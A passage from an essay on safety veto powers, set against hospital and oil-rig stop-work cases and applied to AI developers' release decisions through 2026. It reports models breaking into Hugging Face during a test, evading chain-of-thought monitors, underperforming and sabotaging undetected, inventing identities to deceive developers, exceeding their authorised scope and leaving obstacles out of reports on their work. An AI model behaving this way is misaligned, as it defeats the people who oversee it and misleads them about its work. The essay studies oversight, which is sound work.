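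One incident did much to persuade staff that executives would support them. A nurse noticed that a cancer patient had not had two tests required before chemotherapy, and the doctor told her to start anyway. She called the chief of cancer services, who took her side. The doctor then shouted at the nurse over the phone. She reported that too, and the hospital took him off duty while it investigated. In the refusal formula's terms, her colleagues learned that *q* was high and *k* was lower than they had feared.

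The responsible executive also could not overrule an alert without the agreement of the head of quality, who took doubtful cases to the chief executive. Since January 2007, a red alert has stayed open until a board committee is satisfied with the remedy, and the committee sometimes tells executives to do more.

It is harder to say whether all this made patients safer. Professional liability claims fell by 74% between May 2005 and May 2015, according to Virginia Mason Institute, which promotes the hospital's methods. But the hospital had also begun apologising to patients and paying for the consequences of its mistakes, which could reduce claims without reducing harm. In 2016 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, made a surprise visit and found 29 areas where Virginia Mason fell short, according to Associated Press' *Virginia Mason denied full accreditation after inspection*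 (2016). Becker's Hospital Review's *Virginia Mason regains full Joint Commission accreditation* notes that the hospital fixed these problems within months. Staff had been calling hundreds of alerts a month, yet the inspectors still found problems that the alerts had not fixed.

The system also failed in its worst case. In November 2004 a technician filled a syringe from the wrong one of three bowls of clear liquid, and a doctor injected Mary McClinton, aged 69, with antiseptic. She died 19 days later. Kenney reports that some people had looked at the bowls beforehand and wondered whether the arrangement was safe, but had said nothing.

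### Stop-work authority in the oil industry

Oil and construction companies commonly give every worker the right to halt a dangerous job. The American Petroleum Institute's *Stop Work Authority* states the rule: "All workers have 'stop work authority'". On paper, this right is as broad as the one Toyota's workers have to stop the line by pulling a cord.

BP and Transocean, the owner of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, both had stop-work programmes when the rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people. In a confidential survey Transocean had commissioned in the weeks before the explosion, many workers said they were worried about safety practices and feared reprisals if they reported mistakes, according to *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (2010).

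Inquiries into the Deepwater Horizon blowout found plenty of reasons to stop work. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) concluded that valves in the well had probably failed to seal, and that nobody had acted on the evidence available before the blowout. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011) reports that a federal panel put most of the blame on BP, but also listed the crew's failure to stop work after multiple hazards and warnings among the contributing causes.

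American offshore rules give workers "the responsibility and authority" to stop work, so a worker may be criticized for stopping a job and blamed for not stopping it. The Chemical Safety Board (2016), a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, thought this could encourage people to avoid noticing danger. British law gives safety representatives powers without a duty to use them, and in Norway a representative who halts work is not liable for the losses.

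The board also criticised the requirement that danger be "imminent" before workers may stop a job. A rig depends on several barriers, and losing one can be serious even while the others hold. Once work has stopped, a person chosen by management decides when it can resume. Even after Deepwater Horizon, fear of losing their jobs kept contractors on a Black Elk Energy platform in the Gulf of Mexico from stopping work before a fatal explosion in 2012.

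Workers may also let unsafe jobs continue for reasons other than fear. At a National Academies workshop, a speaker named Macrae observed that workers in the Gulf tended not to question authority. The RAD Group studied interventions in unsafe work, mainly in oil and gas, and concluded that companies wrongly assume employees know how to stop a job, according to a 2011 press release copied into the forum thread *Deepwater Horizon*. Counts of formal stops can also miss informal ones, such as when a crew quietly hands a job to better-equipped colleagues.

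In November 2017 the Chemical Safety Board voted three to one to withdraw its recommendations for stronger worker participation and protection from retaliation (DCReport, *Chemical Workers Have No Say on Their Own Safety*, 2017). Among its reasons were that the rules already gave workers stop-work authority "without fear of reprisal", and that it accepted that the offshore regulator had no legal power to extend whistleblower protection (Chemical Safety Board, 2017). The legal point may be right, but the existence of stop-work rules is a weak reason. The board itself had warned in its 2016 report that requiring a stop-work programme doesn't guarantee that workers will use it, and that the rules called for the same type of programme BP and Transocean already had at the time of the blowout.

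Toyota and Virginia Mason differ from the oil companies in too many ways for anyone to isolate the cause. But workers at Toyota and Virginia Mason mostly ask for help with small problems, get it quickly and see the result. An oil worker who stops a job does so when time is short and the delay is expensive. This suggests the goodwill argument applies to large refusals but not small ones, which may earn goodwill if they fix something that has been bothering people.

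### Routines for an AI developer

A veto holder who reviews five major models a year can't stay in practice by refusing one every month, but she can use smaller stops. A *question* could require a written answer before the launch plan moves on. A *hold* could stop the launch for two days while testers repeat an experiment. Refusal would remain the last step. David Barousse, a manager at a Gulf shipping company, told Professional Mariner that people misunderstand stop-work authority, which means pausing to re-evaluate the job rather than sending everyone home. The veto holder may start using questions in place of refusals, so she should have to record why each hold ended.

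Firms can also rehearse a refusal. Twice a year, an outside tester could hide a serious finding in the results for an imaginary model and see whether it reaches the person who holds the veto. If she refuses the release, the staff would carry out the refusal as far as revoking the model's access to the deployment system. A rehearsal can expose a missing deputy or a summary that omits bad news. It can't show whether she would stand up to a chief executive with billions of dollars at stake, and I expect most people would be braver in a drill.

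A log of objections should include questions, holds, refusals and concerns that staff withdrew. Each entry needs the date, the evidence, what the objector expected to happen, who decided and what changed. Reputation depends on this record, because a team can't learn from a refusal it never heard about. Lawyers may worry that the log will turn up in court. Washington state gives records that hospitals make under an approved quality plan extra protection from disclosure in lawsuits. AI developers have no obvious equivalent, and without one people may write less down.

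After every launch, even a successful one, someone who did not approve it should compare what happened with the log. The reviewer should also record any delay the veto holder imposed over a danger that later tests ruled out. The holder will be more credible if her colleagues can see that she counts her false alarms. The board should close the most serious entries, as Virginia Mason's board does.

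### An invented audit of 12 launches

Suppose an auditor examines a developer's last 12 launches and finds that the veto holder raised five objections in the first six and one in the last six. The auditor also finds that her median notice of a launch fell from nine days to two, and that the firm loosened its danger threshold three times. Each of these findings could have an innocent explanation or a worrying one.

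| Finding (invented) | Innocent reading | Worrying reading | Document that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections fall from five to one | Teams have learned what she wants and fix problems first | She has given up, or no longer sees the problems | Early drafts of the launch plans, compared with the versions she received |
| Median notice falls from nine days to two | Her staff now join the tests early, so the formal notice matters less | Teams send her the results too late to act on | The access records showing when she or her staff first opened the test results |
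| Threshold loosened three times | Better tests or safeguards justified the changes | The firm moved the threshold because a model had crossed it | The dated request for each change, beside the dates of the test results |

Chance could explain some of the drop in objections. If each of the six objections was equally likely to fall in either half, five or more would fall in the first half about 11% of the time.

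The shorter notice could explain nearly all of the drop in objections. If every launch had the median notice for its half, the veto holder had 54 days to examine the first six launches and 12 days for the last six. That is one objection per 11 days in the first half and one per 12 days in the second. She may be as willing to object as before, but with less than a quarter of the time to find anything. An auditor who treated the shorter notice and the fewer objections as separate warning signs would be counting one problem twice.

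The auditor should also apply the old threshold to the three models. If all three would have passed, the changes made no difference to these releases, although they may matter for the next model. If they would have failed, and the request for each change came a few days after the results, the firm has changed its threshold to fit the results, as Lehman did with its risk limit.

Some of these documents may be missing, in which case the auditor could ask the firm to restore nine days' notice for the next three launches. If objections resume, lack of time was probably suppressing them. If none do, short notice is an unlikely explanation, and the auditor should talk to the holder and to the testers who used to bring her problems.

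### Auditors, state laws and embedded evaluators

An auditor needs some right to see these records. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

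The value of those audits depends heavily on the standards. An auditor who only checked for a safety committee and a written policy would have passed the oil companies' stop-work programmes. A useful standard would require the auditor to choose several releases and trace each from the first test result to the final decision. The companies will also pay their own auditors, which gives auditors who want to be rehired some reason to be lenient.

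State laws are compulsory, but they mostly require disclosure. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours. Its fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company it covers, so embarrassment may deter developers more than the fine does. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

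Incident reports could help an assessor, because launches that went wrong are the best test of an unused veto. Whistleblower protection lowers *k* for the testers who supply the holder with information. But incident reports arrive after the release, and none of these duties requires a developer to get permission before releasing.

Embedded evaluators might see problems sooner. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee-like access" to the company's systems. In November the company announced a programme that places staff from four organisations inside it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations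 seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work, said evaluators get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both sides may be right. Access to a model helps evaluators judge whether it is dangerous, but to judge the veto they need to know who heard about the danger and what those people did next. Much of that evidence is in messages, and evaluators who have to go through the company to get it may not ask.

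### Whether companies should decide at all

All these checks leave the release decision with the developer, which the journalist Jasper Jackson thinks is the mistake. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), he praised OpenAI for cancelling a release but argued that governments should assess models and decide which are safe enough. A developer gains from having the best model on the market, and customers threaten to leave when it delays a release. Even if one company behaves well, its competitors may not. Jackson also pointed to OpenAI's repeated failures to secure its models and its slowness in telling Australian officials about a breach.

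The argument is strongest where the harm would fall on people outside the company. A licence would also ease the problem that led Anthropic to retreat from its promise to pause. Every developer under the same regulator would face the same rule, so a careful one would lose less by waiting.

A regulator may know too little about the systems it oversees, as the Federal Aviation Administration did about MCAS on the 737 MAX. A licensing agency for AI would have to compete with developers for staff, and if it were slow, it could delay urgent security fixes. Developers abroad could ignore it. Managers might also become less careful if they felt safety was the government's job, as Pernell and her colleagues think bank managers did after their banks appointed chief risk officers.

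Most of these objections are reasons to build the agency well and to keep the internal veto beside it. They don't show that a company should make the final decision about a risk to everyone else. The objection about foreign developers is harder to answer, because a national licence can't stop someone from downloading a model released elsewhere.

A more limited proposal would borrow from the Chemical Safety Board, which wanted the offshore regulator to step in whenever workers and managers disagreed about restarting a job. For AI, a public authority would rule only when a developer wanted to override its own veto holder. It would need far fewer staff than a full licensing system, and the holder would know that someone with no stake in the launch would rule on her refusal. But the authority would never hear about a launch on which the holder stayed silent, so it would also need the power to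 open cases itself and to hear from employees as well as the holder.

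## Applying the checks to AI developers' release decisions

Outsiders can usually find out when an AI developer released a model, but rarely who could have stopped the release or what that person knew then. Most of the evidence comes from company announcements and from employees who disagreed with them.

### OpenAI's directors and the joint safety board, 2022–2023

Before OpenAI had any of its current committees, it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor, to review new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without waiting for the board's approval.

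The test became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the New York Times. Microsoft first denied that the Indian trials had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had and that the board had approved them only afterwards. Kokotajlo also alleged that the board heard reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users and did nothing to stop a wider rollout. Microsoft said Bing's public launch in early 2023 had gone through review.

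The board couldn't refuse a test it didn't know about, so the bypass is no evidence of how its members would have decided. Their later approval is only weak evidence, because users already had the model by then.

OpenAI's own directors were no better informed. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), one of them learned of the Indian test from an employee, just after a long board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one of the three.

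On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

When the directors fired Altman, they were not refusing a release. According to OpenAI in March 2024, an outside law firm found that worries about product safety did not cause the dismissal. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, replied by citing the law firm's findings.

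The dismissal is still the best test so far of whether people at OpenAI would comply with its directors' formal power. Nobody had the right to overrule the directors, but the staff, investors and Microsoft made the decision unworkable. This fits Chester Barnard's account of authority, since the directors barely explained themselves and many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Accepting a delay to one model is much easier for staff than accepting the loss of their chief executive, so a refusal to release a model today could well stand. But anyone who joins the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) knows what happened to the directors who used their power in 2023, and may be reluctant to use their own.

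### Shorter tests and a bad update, 2024–2025

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months after training it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*. In May 2024, it squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, the Washington Post reported that July. Employees told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe, and one said, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the testing team said the team had completed the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI's spokeswoman denied that the company had cut corners but agreed that the launch had been stressful.

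When OpenAI published its results in August, it rated GPT-4o's overall risk as "medium". Its rules at the time allowed it to release models with that rating, so longer testing might have led to the same decision. But anyone who wanted to refuse the release had about a week to find a reason, and the launch date was already fixed.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned that same week. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike held no veto, but the position he described resembles that of NASA's safety staff, who depended on the shuttle programme for money.

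OpenAI announced the SSC two weeks after the GPT-4o launch. ITPro lists its leaders as Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, so the chief executive helped oversee his own releases. In September 2024 OpenAI turned it into an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, with D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone as the other members. Altman's departure from the committee removed the most obvious conflict of interest, though directors who approve of his plans can still agree with him too readily.

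In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the report on safety tests that it normally publishes with a major model, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That description may have been fair, but it meant that how much the public learned about the tests depended on how OpenAI classified the model.

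On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged some of them in harmful ideas. It started to withdraw the update three days later. In its 2 May account of the mistake, OpenAI said some expert testers had thought the model "felt" slightly off. The company went ahead because its standard tests looked good and the users in a trial liked the new version, a decision it described in the account as "the wrong call".

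OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, so the testers had only an impression to weigh against the figures. They were in much the same position as Roger Boisjoly, who could not quantify his worry about Challenger's seals. OpenAI's account mentions neither the SSC nor the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and there is no public sign that either saw the update in advance. A competent veto holder might have approved it anyway, given such thin evidence of a problem, so the launch should lower an observer's confidence in the veto only a little. OpenAI addressed the problem by promising to treat deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers look good.

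Two months later Altman postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, saying that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests. The company then trained the model to be as dangerous as it could make it, to see what an attacker might achieve. In its published report on the model, OpenAI said that the SAG had reviewed the results and concluded that they stayed below the "High" threshold. The release followed in August 2025. So OpenAI has in the past named both the executive who announced a delay and the group that reviewed the evidence.

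### The Astra slowdown, August 2026

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI was not monitoring it. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A veto holder would have had no reason to stop the test, because the people who might have warned her didn't see the danger either.

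The next warning reached decision-makers quickly. Over a few days in early August, tests showed that Astra, a different model, was unexpectedly good at hacking. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. It told the public the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

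OpenAI treated Astra as Critical before anyone had proved it was. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead, which is where Challenger's managers should have left it. A monitoring rule has the same effect. When an automated monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

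The slowdown was expensive. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A company could announce a pause for publicity, but it is less likely to pay for that much extra computing for the same reason.

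Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. If so, the slowdown is better evidence that the written trigger works than that any veto holder is effective, because a written rule can restrain a company without anyone having to be brave. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), no frontier developer had publicly slowed a model over cyber risks before.

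Two details are less reassuring. OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, so staff knew what test results the company expected. It also announced its plan to change the Preparedness Framework while Astra was still waiting for approval under it, which looks similar to Lehman raising its risk limit. But OpenAI kept the old thresholds for Astra, and said it wanted a broader framework with stronger evidence of good behaviour.

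### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first public warning. Altman, quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, said it had taken "some extra time" to meet the company's safety and alignment standards.

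OpenAI had good evidence in Astra's favour. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

OpenAI also knew of a serious weakness. It checks its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI pointed out that these were adversarial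 tests and that Astra broke fewer safety rules than Sol overall.

OpenAI restricted the release. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and a few days later to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got access to its most advanced hacking abilities. These restrictions may be signs of deterrence, but OpenAI has not published the first draft of its launch plan, so outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer added them or the product team proposed them.

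The government may have had some influence. OpenAI disclosed in GPT-5.6's system card that it had limited the model's first release to a small group of partners at the US government's request. For Astra, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the company had gone through the standard testing with the government, which asked for no changes. The post expresses doubt that the officials in charge of the testing understood the model.

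Some of the reassuring evidence weakened after the launch. On 9 September OpenAI revised *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to emphasise that an absence of observed failures did not show the model was reliable in other settings. On 28 September Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Astra had invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Jackson notes that Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but also attacked targets it had described as real.

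The institute's results conflict with OpenAI's description of the model as better behaved, perhaps because the two used different tests. To judge the September decision, an assessor would need to know whether anyone at OpenAI had seen the institute's findings, or anything like them, before the launch. If nobody had, the launch suggests a gap in testing; otherwise, the assessor should find out how far the warning got within the company.

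### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that did not happen

On 27 September the Guardian reported that OpenAI had halted training of its latest models amid increasing reports of AI agents going rogue. The next day the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed the cancellation. The model was due to launch in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October and could do more complex work with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

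Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. It showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. Jain also said it did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

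OpenAI cancelled the model the day before its annual developer conference, which made the decision embarrassing as well as expensive. Jackson expected people to dismiss the cancellation as a stunt to make OpenAI's technology sound powerful. He thought the general complaint about hype had some merit, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

No public account attributes the cancellation to the SAG, the SSC or Altman. Researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the decision, but this doesn't show that they made it. CBS News reports only that OpenAI "has chosen not to release" the model. The announcements about the August slowdown and the September release attribute every decision to "we".

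Several different events could have led to the same announcement. Jain's staff may have persuaded Altman directly, or he may have followed a recommendation from the SAG. Neither would be evidence that the SSC's veto had an effect. A warning from the committee would be, and so would a product team's decision to drop the model because it expected one.

The stated reasons don't show whether the launch was cancelled under the Preparedness Framework's ordinary test or under a wider power, such as the SSC's right to halt a model that meets every threshold. Deception is not one of the framework's three kinds of capability, which might suggest a wider power. But a model with Critical cyber capability needs safeguards against its own unauthorised actions, so a model that exceeds its instructions could also fail the ordinary test. Four dated documents would probably settle this: the evaluation results,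 the SAG's recommendation, the message that cancelled the launch, and the minutes of any SSC meeting in September.

Whoever made the decision, the cancellation shows that someone with the power to act heard the bad news before the launch, in a form they took seriously. OpenAI could not have claimed this about the April 2025 update.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra while working on the failings that had stopped that model. On 26 October, OpenAI published safety test results for another model with the same version number, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test for avoiding deceptive interactions with users. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

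OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 mainly with GPT-6 Astra in its summary of the new model's tests, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through point by point in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of long, independent tasks. This suggests OpenAI had largely corrected GPT-6.1's tendency to exceed its instructions. But GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes this behavior in a section headed "Blocker Deception".

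So the model that OpenAI released still seems to have a version of the problem with honest reporting, one of the two weaknesses Jain had named. GPT-6.1 may have been far worse, and omitting an obstacle is a milder fault than inventing a result. Comparing all three models' scores on the same tests would show whether OpenAI fixed the model or became more tolerant of the fault.

OpenAI also adjusted which high-risk requests the new models refuse, after finding that the models were easier to trick, and strengthened its protections against competitors copying them. It applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet. These mattered more than before because GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released that reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

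GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra was harder still. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and it more often showed signs of knowing that it was being tested. OpenAI therefore released two models in a row with the same worsening weakness, and compared each with the one before.

This resembles the gradual acceptance of damage to Challenger's O-rings. Mowshowitz argues that if models become more capable and the tests less reliable, an unchanged alignment score means safety is getting worse. Unlike NASA, OpenAI published the bad news at the top of its own report, but publication doesn't stop worse results from gradually becoming acceptable. A fixed limit on how well a model may evade monitoring, set before the next model's tests begin, would protect better than comparing the model with its predecessor.

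### A resignation at OpenAI

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

Both statements could be true. A company can cancel one bad model and still wear down the people who find the problems. Robinson's job let him see unusually well both what testers wrote and what OpenAI published, so an assessor should ask him which findings changed between the two and who changed them. Specific edits are easier to check than a general complaint about culture because each was made by a particular person on a particular date.

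### Anthropic: restraint without a veto holder

In the summer of 2022, before it had a product, Anthropic had a working version of its Claude chatbot and chose not to release it because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's restraint was Amodei's own choice rather than a veto.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. As with Astra, uncertainty was enough to trigger the safeguards. But about a week earlier Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security requirements, so that it no longer had to protect the model's weights against certain insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, criticised the timing.

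Anthropic loosened a security standard days before it had to meet it, which freezing thresholds at the start of testing would prevent. The company recorded the change in its policy's public list of amendments and kept the protections against outside thieves, and the old requirement may have been impractical. An assessor would still want to know when someone first requested the change, and whether that person knew Opus 4 would need the standard.

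In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its 2023 commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would help nobody if competitors were racing ahead. That argument can be made against nearly every refusal to approve a release, and a veto holder at Anthropic could no longer answer it by pointing to a written commitment.

Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, told Time that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The timing also gives grounds for suspicion, because that same month Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it was becoming harder to rule out its next capability thresholds. Critics returned to the decision in November, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

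Anthropic's conduct since then has been more cautious than the change might suggest. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. It wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The company gave up a large amount of revenue voluntarily, and outsiders know of no rule or refusal that made it do so. That is creditable and is evidence of the present management's judgement, but it doesn't show what would happen if management wanted to release a dangerous model and somebody else objected.

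Staff at both companies had become more worried by the autumn. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. In response, OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back.

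Axios also described a debate about keeping future models for internal use only. Anthropic said that this would not make a model safe, and the Hugging Face break-in supports that view, since the model responsible was not available to customers. A deployment veto does little against this danger unless it also covers internal use. OpenAI has taken a small step towards this. Since the summer, its Astra models have had to pass what OpenAI calls "blocking alignment evaluations" before staff can use them widely as coding agents.

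The Axios report can't show how many employees share these doubts, or how many have raised them with someone who could stop a release. An assessor at either company could compare the worries staff shared with journalists with the objections in internal records. If staff shared many more worries with journalists, they have stopped expecting internal objections to work.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

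Google's release of its Bard chatbot is one of the few documented cases in which a safety objection reached senior management but did not stop the launch. Shortly before Bard opened to the public in March 2023, reviewers on Google's responsible innovation team submitted a risk evaluation in which they concluded that it was not ready and could cause harm. Bloomberg reported the next month, citing two people, that the team's head, Jen Gennai, had overruled the evaluation. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and taken the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with more safeguards.

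On either account the reviewers had no veto. But if Gennai is right, their objection reached the people who decided and may have helped produce the conditions on the launch. Google relied heavily on the label "experimental". In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public under that label and did not publish the model's safety report until weeks later, though it said it had tested the model before release. There is little public evidence of who could have blocked the release of any of Google DeepMind's later models.

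Microsoft has mostly changed its AI releases after outsiders complained. Ten days after it launched its GPT-4-based Bing chatbot in February 2023, it limited conversations to five exchanges, because long ones had led the chatbot to threaten users and declare its love for a journalist. In May 2024 it announced Recall, a feature that regularly takes screenshots of a user's screen. After security researchers showed that thieves could easily read the stored data, Microsoft postponed the launch days before it was due and didn't release Recall widely until April 2025. The delay is a sign of deterrence by outside critics, not by an internal veto.

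At Meta, a sign-off failed because the reviewers approved something they should have refused. In August 2025 Reuters obtained internal standards that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed the document was authentic, said the examples were mistakes and removed them.

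Meta had an incident like OpenAI's. In August 2026 it disclosed that a model in development had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the model's internet access, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls* (2026). Meta deserves credit for the disclosure, but it does not show who inside the company could have stopped the test.

Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, has the weakest record of refusals. On 8 July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler on X. The company apologised and blamed a change to Grok's instructions. It launched a new model, Grok 4, the day after the posts, but published no safety report for it until August. In January 2026 Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent. CNN, citing a source, reported that Musk had complained in a meeting about restrictions on the image generator,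 and that three members of xAI's small safety team had left around that time. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. xAI blocked sexualised edits of real people after regulators in several countries intervened. If CNN's source is right, a safety officer at xAI would have had to refuse the company's owner.

### The decisions compared

The table lists the main decisions alongside the warning signs from NASA and Boeing and the traces of deterrence. A blank on the public record may only mean that the company kept the evidence private. Moved dates and conditions are fairly common. Publicly known disputes that were escalated to senior leaders are very rare, and the one at Google ended in a launch. There is no publicly known case yet of a veto holder stopping a model that others wanted to release.

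| Decision | Who decided, on the public record | Warning signs | Traces of deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft, before the joint board's approval | The board learned of the test too late | None known |
| Bard, March 2023 | Senior Google leaders | Managers overrode or reworked a negative risk evaluation | A dispute taken upward; a limited launch |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI; no person named | About a week for the main risk tests; a launch date fixed in advance | None known |
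| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI; no person named | Testers' doubts lost to favourable figures | None before release; new grounds for blocking launches afterwards |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic; no person named | A security standard narrowed about a week before it applied | Stricter protections as a precaution |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, summer 2025 | Altman announced the delay; the SAG reviewed the tests | None known | A moved date, with the time spent on safety tests |
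| End of Anthropic's pause commitment, February 2026 | Anthropic; Kaplan gave the reasons | A rule loosened as models approached its thresholds | None known |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic; no rule required it | None known | Access for selected organisations only |
| Astra slowdown, August 2026 | OpenAI, under its framework | A promise of eventual release before testing ended | A moved date; costly new safeguards |
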